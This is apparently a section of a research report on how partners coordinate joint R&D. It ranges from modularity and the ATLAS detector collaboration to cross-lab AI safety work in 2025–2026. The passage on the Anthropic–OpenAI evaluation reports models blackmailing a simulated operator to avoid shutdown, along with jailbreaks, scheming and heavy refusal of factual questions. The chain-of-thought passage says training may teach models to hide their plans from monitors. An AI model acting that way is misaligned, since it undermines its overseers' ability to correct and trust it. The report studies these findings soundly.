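Gerwin (2004), in *Coordinating new product development in strategic alliances*, specifies conditions under which an alliance can coordinate a project more easily than a single company could. He attributes performance problems to gaps between the coordination a project requires and the coordination it gets. In principle, partners can close such a gap by adding meetings and authority, or by redesigning the work so that it requires less coordination.

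### Splitting the work

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's book *Design Rules* (2000) is a standard work on this kind of redesign. Its central concept is modularity, which Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2024) summarize as the degree to which an organization can divide its tasks or processes into smaller parts. Design rules are decisions, mainly about how the parts will fit together, that everyone accepts before they start working separately. For example, if the partners fix the format of the sensor's data, the hardware firm can change anything inside the sensor without telling the software firm, as long as the data still arrive in that format.

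The potential savings are large. In the earlier numerical example, a joint committee handled the fully reciprocal project with the fewest staff-days, 1,982 including the work of setting it up and running it. If design rules remove eight of the nine links between the firms, only 36 problems remain, which take 360 staff-days under a simple contract. Redesigning the work therefore requires the fewest staff-days overall if the redesign itself takes fewer than 1,622. A study that takes the tasks as given would leave out this option.

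That cost has two parts. Somebody has to work out the rules, which requires knowing how the tasks affect each other, and the partners then have to follow the rules even when a different design would have been better. The payoff table for the sensor and the program illustrates the second part. If the partners agree at the outset to keep the old sensor, nobody will be surprised by a change in the hardware, but their total payoff can't exceed 1.0. If they agree on the new sensor, it can reach 1.6. How good a rule they choose depends on what they know when they adopt it.

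Partners can also leave the product unchanged and make each team responsible for one component. Scholars call this match between a product's structure and its organization mirroring. Querbes and Frenken (2018), in *Grounding the “mirroring hypothesis”*, used an NK model to study when it helps. In the model, perfect mirroring performed well only for products with many components and low complexity, while imperfect mirroring suited products with few components and high complexity. Dividing teams by component therefore does little good if the components still depend heavily on each other.

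### Who has to predict whom

Partners who cannot separate their tasks may still be able to reduce the need for coordination. Suppose two honest firms both want the highest total, which is now 1.0. If either one replaces its component, the total rises to 1.2. If both do so in the same month, each expecting an improvement, the new components clash and the total falls to 0.4. The firms' interests agree completely, but they fail because neither predicted what the other would do.

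Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012), in *Organization design*, call this kind of connection epistemic interdependence. It arises when the best action for one person, team or firm depends on what another will do, so the first needs "predictive knowledge" about the other. They distinguish interdependence between tasks from interdependence between the agents who perform them. A sensor and its program remain connected however the firms arrange the work. But if the software firm waits for the finished sensor, it can examine the sensor instead of predicting what the hardware firm will do.

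If the sensor takes four months and the program five, developing them one after the other takes nine months, while developing them in parallel takes five. If a wrong prediction adds six months of repairs, parallel work is still faster on average as long as the chance of a wrong prediction is below two thirds. Partners under time pressure will often choose to work in parallel, which creates a need for coordination that the technology alone does not require.

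Puranam and colleagues add that interdependent agents need not exchange information if they can predict each other's actions without it. A rule that the hardware firm replaces components only in odd months and the software firm only in even months would have prevented the clash. So would a telephone call or a manager with authority over both firms. Authority is thus one of several remedies for a failure of prediction, and in simple cases it is probably the most expensive. This also weakens the inference from connected tasks to high coordination costs in studies based on alliance announcements, because two alliances with equally connected tasks can need very different amounts of coordination if only one pair of partners can predict each other.

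Information can also partly replace direct connections between tasks. *Managing interdependencies in globally‐distributed software development* recommends that distant teams make their tasks less interdependent and their information more interdependent. In an alliance, each firm might build its own component but see the other's current plans and test results. Honest partners can do this under a contract, but partners who fear each other may prefer incompatible components to giving a rival that much information.

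### Why early research resists a clean split

Both remedies require partners to know something about the work beforehand. They need to know which tasks are connected to write design rules, and roughly what each partner will do to predict each other. In early research they often know neither. An account of research on how organizations assign work notes that in research and development the tasks, and even the outcome, are often poorly defined at the start (UC Riverside, 2020).

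Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, argue that this has changed organization design more generally. The classic theories, including Thompson's, assumed that managers understood the work well enough to divide it in advance. Much work today is too unpredictable for that. Employees discover new tasks as they go and choose some of them for themselves, which changes who depends on whom. Raveendran and colleagues therefore want researchers to pay more attention to what employees know and what goals they share, because these still guide them when nobody has defined their tasks.

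Their review leaves out research on alliances, where such freedom is harder to grant. An engineer inside one company can usually take up an unexpected problem in the next department. In an alliance, the same problem may lie outside the contract, involve knowledge the employer wants to protect, or belong to the partner. A joint company would make it easier for the engineer to work on the problem, as would a contract that defines a broad area of joint research and lets a shared team choose its own tasks within it.

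The partners can also postpone dividing the work. They might work closely for the first six months, until they understand how the sensor and the program affect each other, and then fix the interface and continue separately. They would need close coordination for only six months instead of three years, which makes a joint company with high set-up costs harder to justify. Rivals who divide the research on the first day to protect their secrets avoid even those six months of close work, but they must choose the interface when they know least about it.

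## How large scientific collaborations coordinate

Commercial alliances rarely combine heavy interdependence with little risk that one partner will exploit another. Research projects shared by several universities or laboratories come closer. Their members have to fit their work together, but they usually publish the results, and nobody's sales depend on keeping the methods secret. If interdependence alone leads honest partners to adopt hierarchy, the most interdependent of these projects should be the most hierarchical.

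The comparison is rough, because the scholars who studied these projects were not testing theories of shared ownership. Universities seldom form a joint company for a research project, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against equity. Scientists also have some reason to cheat, though less than rival firms do, because they compete for grants, posts and credit, and a group can lose years of work if a project adopts another group's technology.

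### Projects that span several universities

In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. They compared the investigators' coordination activities with project outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Coordination activities predicted better outcomes, especially when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to each other. Collaborators can do both without a common superior. Dividing tasks clearly reduces how often they need to consult each other, and sharing knowledge helps them predict what the others will do.

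Projects that involved more universities had fewer coordination activities, although they presumably needed more. Gulati and Singh's argument implies the opposite, because partners who expect high coordination costs should build more structure. Perhaps the investigators underestimated how much their tasks depended on each other. Or they may have known what was missing but been unable to pay for it, since a research grant leaves little money for managers.

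An earlier study by Cummings and Kiesler (2005), summarized in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, covered 62 collaborations that one National Science Foundation program supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects with lead investigators from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Projects that drew on more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those with fewer. Coordination problems therefore seem to come less from differences in expertise than from distance and separate institutions.

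The difference between institutions and distance matters for the choice of alliance form, because a joint company would give people one employer but leave them just as far apart if they stayed in their old offices. Cummings and Kiesler found that bringing distant researchers together physically reduced the harm slightly, which is modest support for a shared site over a shared owner. The evidence is also limited because the projects reported their own outcomes, and researchers may recruit more universities for problems that are harder to begin with.

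These studies show that poor coordination is a problem even where commercial secrets matter little. They don't show that authority would solve it, because probably few of the projects tried it. A professor who leads such a project normally can't give orders to a professor at another university.

### More interdependence, less formality

Some collaborations in physics have a chain of command. *The organization of scientific collaborations* (Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum, 2002) compared 53 multi-institution collaborations in physics and related sciences and sorted them by similarity into four types, ranging from bureaucratic through leaderless and non-specialized to participatory. Projects in field sciences such as space science and geophysics tended to be more formal and tightly managed, while those in laboratory sciences such as materials science tended to be smaller and looser. Particle physics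 was overwhelmingly participatory.

Chompalov and colleagues also found that projects whose members depended more on each other to collect data, analyse it and communicate the results tended to have less central leadership and less formal organization. Gulati and Singh found nearly the opposite for alliances. Chompalov's result agrees with Thompson, who matched reciprocal interdependence with mutual adjustment, and with Guerras and Montoro's finding that research partners used informal mechanisms more than formal ones.

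However, the finding concerns only the scientific part of what a collaboration has to organize. Teams that analyse their data as equals may still need a strict schedule to get their instruments onto one spacecraft before launch. The loose organization may also have led to the interdependence, because scientists who dislike bureaucracy can choose to analyse all the data together.

Difficulty in reaching an agreement may explain a collaboration's formality better than connected tasks do. Genuth, Chompalov and Shrum (2000), in *How experiments begin*, found that, among 53 collaborations, those that had more difficulty forming became more formal in their organization and management. Two groups that argue for a year about who will build which instrument have good reason to put their agreement in writing. They may have argued because their interests diverged or because the work was hard to divide,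 so even here cooperation and coordination are difficult to separate.

The 53 collaborations showed no association between size and perceived success, whereas Cummings and Kiesler found worse outcomes in projects with more universities. The two results are compatible if large physics projects plan for their size from the start and university projects do not. The evidence on physics is fairly detailed. Three researchers interviewed 600 participants for this work, according to *Structures of Scientific Collaboration*, a Physics Today review of the later book on it. Chompalov and colleagues warn against treating particle physics as typical, and they attribute the common belief that scientific projects are informal to a narrow focus on that field. An example from particle physics can therefore show that a huge project can work without much hierarchy, but not that most projects could.

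### The ATLAS detector

ATLAS is a particle detector at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. Physicists used it in the discovery of the Higgs boson. It is 45 metres long, weighs about 7,000 tons and stands in a cavern 100 metres underground. Nearly 3,000 specialists from 175 institutions designed and built it over 18 years. In *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN*, Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy (2014) used minutes, internal reports, about 128,000 e-mails and 108 interviews to reconstruct how the specialists settled on a design.

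The detector's main parts are nested in layers. The inner detector records the tracks of particles, the calorimeter around it measures their energy, and the muon spectrometer on the outside tracks muons, which are particles that pass through the other layers. A choice in one layer can spoil the measurements in another, so one team's reasonable decision can change what another team has to build, as with the drug trial and the tablet. For instance, the technology recommended for the inner detector used more material than the calorimeter scientists had expected. Particles that hit this extra material would produce showers of new particles, which would bias the energy measurements. Some calorimeter scientists therefore proposed a different design that would detect the showers before they entered the calorimeter.

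The institutes could not avoid such surprises by fixing the interfaces at the start. No earlier detector had faced such high energies, radiation levels and collision rates, and some of the necessary technologies did not exist yet. Scientists could simulate a component and sometimes test a prototype, but they could test the complete detector only after building it.

The institutes also disagreed about what to build. ATLAS formed when two groups, EAGLE and ASCOT, merged after they had already begun work on competing designs. CERN had sought a merger because resources were limited. The groups largely agreed on the scientific goals, but each wanted its own technologies in the joint detector. They had to coordinate so that the parts would fit together, and they also had a cooperation problem because whoever lost the argument might stop contributing.

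### How the physicists settled design conflicts

ATLAS set up a temporary review panel for each major subsystem. A panel included advocates of the competing designs, "neutral" scientists who worked on other parts of the detector, and sometimes outsiders. The advocates had to share their documents beforehand. Each side presented its results and sent the other hostile written questions, which had to be answered at the next meeting. Several panels spent one to two years on this before recommending a design.

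The calorimeter panel shows why this took so long. The rival teams had both simulated their designs, but with such different assumptions that nobody could compare the results fairly, so the panel decided to wait for test results from prototypes. A manager could have chosen a design immediately and saved several months, but without knowing which one was better. In the earlier numerical example, a joint venture's manager settled each problem faster than two separate firms, but that saving is worth much less when the manager has to guess.

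Scientists outside the panels could take part too, because the panels circulated their proceedings by e-mail and on the web. In 1993 one such scientist wrote to the panel on the muon spectrometer. The panel seemed to be heading towards the conclusion that the spectrometer's precision detectors need not measure a second coordinate, because a separate detector would. The scientist accepted the premises but argued that the conclusion did not follow and would have bad side effects. In a company, this objection might have had to pass through two managers before it reached anyone who could use it.

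Tuertscher and colleagues argue that these disputes spread knowledge between teams as well as selecting designs. Each team had to learn enough about its rival's technology to criticize it, and teams working on neighbouring parts learned what to expect from both. Tuertscher and colleagues call the result interlaced knowledge, meaning pockets of shared knowledge within and between the groups that build different parts. It helped the groups work separately afterward, notice unforeseen connections, and have fewer and milder mismatches when they put the parts together. The argument builds on Puranam and colleagues' idea of predictive knowledge, but at ATLAS no one could simply predict what another group would do, because that group did not yet know either.

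The process also had to keep groups in the project after their designs were rejected. Tuertscher and colleagues give two reasons why a central authority would not have worked. No individual or small group understood enough of the technology to choose well, and a group might have left with its staff and money if the authority had rejected its design. The first reason is about coordination and limits the use of hierarchy even among honest partners. The second is about cooperation, and it would apply to any project that people can freely leave. ATLAS therefore does not show how its members would have organized themselves if only coordination had mattered.

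### Who can decide, and what the memorandum binds

The highest formal decision-making body at ATLAS is its collaboration board, on which each institute has one vote, whatever its size or contribution. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, so if all 175 institutes vote, 117 must be in favour and any 59 can block a proposal. Requiring unanimity would have been unworkable, because even if each institute independently had a 90% chance of accepting a reasonable proposal, the chance of all 175 accepting it would be about one in 100 million.

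In practice the board usually confirms what the members have already agreed. During regular collaboration weeks, working groups report at an open meeting, and the board meets only at the end, so that its members have heard the discussion. The working groups can only make recommendations. A separate executive board reviews schedules and the use of money and staff. The collaboration elects a spokesperson, who can steer discussions and arbitrate on request but has no formal authority over the participants, because they report to their own institutes.

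The institutes joined through a memorandum of understanding that no one can enforce in court. Two comparable documents from other CERN experiments are not legally binding either: the CMS Collaboration's *MoU for M&O* (2002), which covers the maintenance and operation of another large detector, and the NA62 Collaboration's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2011). If a member of NA62 defaults, the collaboration deals with it first, and a finance committee takes over if necessary. Under CERN's general conditions for experiments, such a committee consists of representatives of the funding agencies or institutes and the managements of CERN and the collaboration. The organizations that pay for the work can thus see who has failed to deliver, which probably deters more defaults than a lawsuit would.

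Nobody can enforce the ATLAS memorandum, but it specifies in detail who will deliver what. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Update of the ATLAS Detector funding by Funding Agency* (2007) and the accompanying annexes divide the work down to the cables. Seven contributors shared the commitment for the chips that read out the semiconductor tracker, a part of the inner detector, with American institutes taking 50 percent and Norwegian institutes 2.8 percent. For the tracker's central section, groups in Japan, Sweden, Britain and the United States had to mount the chips on small circuit boards. Four clusters of institutes would then build the boards into modules, and other teams would fix the modules to cylinders. Each step had a requested delivery period, the last of which ended in December 2002.

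By this stage the work had become largely sequential. The physicists had argued about the design while every part still affected every other, and they relied on a list of parts and dates only afterward. This fits Thompson's advice for reciprocal and sequential tasks. ATLAS also didn't have to choose all its interfaces when its members knew least about the detector. However, Tuertscher and colleagues point out that the groups treated the division of work as provisional and kept talking to each other, because tasks that look sequential on paper can still have hidden connections.

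The annexes also show a weakness of voluntary work. Some items are labeled "not covered", including 15.6 percent of the tracker's external cables and three quarters of a disk system for storing a day's raw data. A company could assign these tasks to a department, but ATLAS had to find an institute willing to take them on.

The ATLAS collaboration board made the parts on which everyone depended into common projects, rather than relying only on separate contributions. These parts were the magnets, the cooling vessels and plant, the radiation shielding and some other items, with an estimated cost of 208.7 million Swiss francs out of about 471 million for the detector. One laboratory could still do most of the design for an item. For example, the Saclay laboratory in France prepared the barrel magnet under contract, and the Japanese laboratory KEK designed and built another magnet as Japan's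 contribution. The common projects are the part of ATLAS that most resembles an equity joint venture, since the members paid together for equipment that nobody could sensibly split, but the members did not have a joint company with its own staff.

ATLAS has more hierarchy below the level of the collaboration. Each institute employs its own people and can tell them what to do. U.S. ATLAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Michigan State University describes a project manager who reported to an associate director at Brookhaven National Laboratory and to the two federal agencies that oversaw the project. CERN itself is a permanent laboratory with its own directors and staff, and is organized very differently from the ATLAS detector collaboration. This difference matters for proposals to build an AI laboratory modelled on CERN.

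The institutes did most of the building for ATLAS before shipping the parts to Geneva. The physicists coordinated mostly through open information, long arguments and a detailed schedule, rather than through a common superior or owner. A senior scientist who strongly supported this process still called it "very costly" and "very painful". ATLAS is also only one success, in a field with decades of practice at this kind of cooperation, and no one built the same detector under a general manager for comparison.

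The most important part is that any member can read almost everything. Firms would find this hard to copy because a company might use a rival's test results to develop a product, while a physicist would use them in a scientific argument. For the two-by-two test, the case suggests that highly interdependent partners with low appropriation hazards might need equity less than the coordination theory predicts. Partners with little to steal from each other have one less reason for equity, and they can also share information freely enough to manage with less authority.

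### Research consortia between firms

Firms that do research together sometimes choose much more structure. The best-known American example is SEMATECH, which fourteen US chip makers founded in 1987. The federal government paid about half the cost. The members built a central facility in Austin, Texas, with its own management, instead of dividing the research among their own laboratories. They sent engineers to work there alongside permanent staff.

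SEMATECH had both a shared site and a chain of command, so its success or failure cannot show which of them mattered. It was a non-profit consortium whose members held no profit-earning shares, so it lacked the financial hostage that transaction cost economists consider important in a joint organization. However, the government subsidy made a central facility much cheaper for the members than an ordinary joint venture would have been. Sharing a building did not remove the members' appropriation concerns. They were reluctant to reveal to rivals how they made their chips, so SEMATECH moved away from developing manufacturing processes jointly and towards helping the equipment suppliers that all its members used.

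Dyer and Powell studied smaller ventures in *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*. They interviewed companies in 18 ventures sponsored by the Advanced Technology Program (ATP), a US government scheme that shared the cost of risky industrial research. All 18 were doing research with possible uses in car manufacturing. Each venture had two to 21 members and had invested at least $5 million, about half of it from the ATP. Twelve were still in progress.

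The companies described success in terms of both cooperation and coordination. The more successful ventures had lower coordination costs and shared more knowledge, which depended on trust. Working in the same place made people share more and made the work easier to organize. Low staff turnover and earlier work with the same partners also helped. Ventures with more than about eight members did worse, although very small ones may have had problems too. The number of pairs of partners who may need to deal with each other rises from 28 with eight firms to 210 with 21.

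Many of the companies thought a hired project manager was worth the high cost. This supports the view that someone should coordinate the tasks, although Dyer and Powell do not say how far such managers could overrule members. The government's own project managers played little part in running the ventures. The government's demanding application process helped more, because it forced the partners to plan thoroughly. One participant said writing the proposal would have been valuable even without the rest of the project. Members also became more committed once they had a grant, which made it easier to plan for the long term but harder to change direction.

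The ATP called all these projects joint ventures, but Dyer and Powell do not report whether the members of any of them owned a company together. Their study therefore supports a shared site and a dedicated manager but offers no evidence on equity. That support is tentative because they drew the findings from interviews and planned to test them later in a survey, and because members of the same venture sometimes disagreed sharply about whether it had succeeded.

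Ventures between direct competitors had the most trouble. They had less trust, shared less information, and generally did worse than ventures between firms at different stages of production, such as a parts maker and its customer. Dyer and Powell add that the results may be split, with some ventures between competitors doing very badly and others very well, but they had too few cases to find out what made the difference.

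## Joint safety work between AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI developers compete directly, like the partners that had the most trouble in the ventures Dyer and Powell studied. They have still begun some cross-lab safety research, and several have promised to agree on common standards. The table classifies these activities by Thompson's three kinds of interdependence: pooled (the results add up), sequential (one task feeds the next) and reciprocal (each task keeps changing the other).

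| Activity | Interdependence | Form of governance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models (2025) | Mostly pooled | Agreement between two companies, no joint body |
| Researchers from several laboratories write a paper on monitoring AI reasoning (2025) | Reciprocal, but only for the text | Co-authorship |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings and methods (since 2023) | Pooled; sequential when a warning leads to a repair | Non-profit association with its own staff |
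| Six companies promise audits and regular standards meetings in the White House Accord (2026) | Pooled audits; reciprocal work while they negotiate standards | Voluntary accord; each company has its own auditor and board committee |
| Companies and governments promise shared evaluation methods and alerts in the Paris Call (2026) | Pooled evaluations; sequential alerts | Voluntary declaration |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards authority (2026) | Pooled if it only sets standards; sequential if it also tests models | Self-regulatory body without government oversight |

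### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They published their results on 27 August 2025 under nearly the same title, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Each company sent its test questions through the other's programming interface, so neither had to hand over the model itself. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters for dangerous requests, that would have interfered with the tests.

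Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) for behaviors including flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Some of the tests used an automated agent that played through invented situations with the models. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about drug synthesis and biological weapons. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when this could keep it running.

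OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more false answers. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 generally had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour.

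OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. Developers also tend to adjust their tests to the models they use every day, so a test that works well on GPT models might give misleading results when Claude behaves in an unfamiliar way, and vice versa. The exercise is therefore better evidence that a rival can find weaknesses than of which company's models were safer.

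The two companies needed little coordination. They had to agree on access and a publication date, but the models were already public, so neither had to redesign a product while the other tested it. A joint company would have had almost nothing to manage. The exercise also exposed few secrets, since any paying customer could use these models, though normally with the safeguards on.

A few weeks before the reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use before the launch of GPT-5. *Wired* reported that Anthropic would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Two firms can thus keep safety work separate from a commercial dispute, at least when the work needs only access that one side can grant and withdraw.

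### A joint paper and a joint association

A month before the two companies published their tests, about forty researchers published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, independent research groups and the British government's AI Security Institute. The paper concerns models that write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text and may notice that the model is planning something harmful.

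Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. A developer who trains a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless may teach it to hide its plans rather than drop them. Other training methods could make the reasoning less readable, and future models might reason without writing anything down. The paper recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model.

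Writing a paper is reciprocal work, because a change to one argument can force a change in another. But co-authors can settle a disagreement with a few e-mails or a weaker sentence, without wasting a year of engineering. The recommended work is mostly pooled, because each developer can measure its own models. It also raises a cooperation problem. If a less readable chain of thought made a model cheaper or more capable, a developer that kept the reasoning readable would be at a disadvantage to one that did not. Better coordination would not remove the incentive to let the reasoning become less readable.

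The most established joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has its own director and staff, and publishes technical reports on how to assess and limit dangerous capabilities. Philanthropists helped it set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

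A single agreement saves the members from negotiating in pairs. The work that follows a warning is usually sequential. One company finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards and describes it to the others, who check their own models and repair them if necessary. The work becomes reciprocal only if one company's repair changes what another has to do, for example because both rely on the same software.

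Like a joint venture, the Forum has its own staff, but its members hold no profit-earning shares in it and still employ their own safety researchers. In this respect it is less integrated than SEMATECH, whose members sent engineers to its central facility. The Forum shows that competitors will pay for a permanent organization to help them exchange information, but it provides little evidence about whether they could run closely connected experiments through one.

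### Promises of common standards

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as a voluntary one-page document in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

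These four layers operate inside each company or between a company and its auditor, so they create no interdependence between the laboratories. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. However, the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

A common test method matters because, without one, equally dangerous models can appear to differ in risk. In an example with invented numbers, two companies test whether their models can break into a computer system, and each model succeeds in 20 percent of single attempts. The first company allows one attempt per system and reports a success rate of 20 percent. The second allows ten and counts the system as broken if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, it reports 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.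 A shared rule on the number of attempts solves this problem and lets the companies test separately. Thompson prescribed such rules for pooled interdependence.

Companies may need to work together more closely to negotiate a test rule than to follow it. If one company proposes ten attempts, another may object that its model needs different tools, which changes the test for everyone. The ATLAS physicists similarly moved from arguing back and forth to working separately, though on a far larger scale.

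The first deadlines came from a meeting with government officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for controlling its models. "Minimum internal standards" for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the board committees should hold their first compliance reviews by then. Auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and the word "internal" does not make clear whether all six companies will use the same ones.

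On paper, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further towards shared work. The companies and governments that signed it agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also commits them to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format and creating a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. A laboratory could add to the repository without consulting the others, as long as it used the agreed format.

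The signatories were more cautious about incidents. They recognized the value of sharing timely information about serious failures of control, including directly between AI companies, but agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. Sequential work could most easily become reciprocal during a live incident. If one company's system attacks a service that another company also uses, each may have to change its response as the other learns more, and the declaration does not settle who would be in charge.

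Sources disagree on who signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and the Canadian technology news site BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it.

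Overlapping promises could cause a coordination problem even if every company acts in good faith. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, while Google and Meta signed only the Accord. If the two groups adopt different test formats or definitions of a serious incident, OpenAI and Anthropic may have to report everything twice, and their results will be comparable with Google's only in the Accord's format.

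### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A third effort may lead to a permanent organization. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

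Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their standards authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the authority's name was tentative and that the working group had considered several well-known people as chief executive. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. An aggregator's claim that it has already launched is unconfirmed, so as of December 2026 it is safest to treat the authority as a plan.

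The new authority's independence is doubtful. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Nobody has yet set out what the new authority could do to a company that ignored its standards. Hassabis also wrote that its funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", which probably means from the companies whose models it would judge.

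In July, Hassabis called for an organization that would itself test the most powerful systems before their release, and he wanted the money partly to pay for the computing power this requires. The later reports describe a less ambitious task, setting standards and certifying auditors, which could leave the testing to others. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the authority would also run its own tests.

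The choice affects how much coordination the authority would have to provide. If it only sets standards, its members' work stays pooled. If it tests models, the work becomes sequential, because a company has to finish a version before the authority can test it and may have to wait for the result before releasing it. If the model fails, the company has to fix it and the authority has to test it again. This loop connects each company closely with the authority but not with the other companies.

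A central testing authority would also replace many separate arrangements. If each company tests every other company's models, three companies need six sets of tests and six companies need 30. With one authority, three companies need three sets and six companies need six. This is a coordination reason for a joint body even when the laboratories do not need to fit their research together. However, a mistake in the authority's only test could affect every model, whereas in the 2025 exercise the two companies ran different tests and found different weaknesses.

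The companies might also want the authority to do the testing because they distrust each other. An unreleased model can reveal a great deal about its developer's progress, so a developer may let a neutral examiner see it but not a rival's engineers. So if the authority does become a testing laboratory, that will not show whether the companies wanted to reduce duplication or to protect their models from rivals.

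### Antitrust objections

Rivals that work together on safety also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that reduce competition. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed with him that day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the companies in a federal court in California (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable.

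The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) explains that they accept a company's decision to slow down on its own, as well as requests to the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The court has not established that any agreement existed, and public statements of support on the same day are not necessarily an agreement. In the latest reported step, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026).

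Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He suggested that the US government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without taking part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. Neither statement establishes what the law allows, but a cautious company lawyer will probably prefer Amodei's position.

The lawsuit does not directly threaten exercises like the 2025 tests, which did not limit what either company could sell. A standards authority is a harder case. If its members agreed not to release a model until it had passed a three-month test, the agreement would delay every member's products, even if the test was entirely about safety. Smaller competitors may also object if they must meet standards they did not help write. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant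 American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not dispute the need for guardrails, and Cohere later signed the Paris Call.

US law already gives some protection to joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, whose first version dates from 1984, requires courts to weigh a covered project's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. Partners that notify the authorities can also limit the damages they might have to pay. The act covers contractual research projects as well as joint companies, so laboratories would not need shared ownership to benefit. It would not obviously protect a promise to develop models more slowly.

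Antitrust risk probably discourages reciprocal work more than pooled work. A lawyer can read the agenda of a quarterly standards meeting in advance, but would find it much harder to supervise engineers from two companies who talk every day and do not know what they will discover, because a conversation about a safety flaw can easily turn to plans for the next model. A joint company with a separate staff might keep such talk away from the parent companies' product teams, but regulators could scrutinize a new company owned by the largest competitors.

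### How closely the laboratories have worked

None of the completed activities required two laboratories to keep redesigning their experiments around each other's results for months. The mutual tests came closest to joint experimental work, but each company could have run its half if the other had withdrawn, as long as it still had access. The monitorability paper needed more back-and-forth but no shared equipment or joint experiment. The promised standards might require hard negotiation, after which each company might do its own testing.

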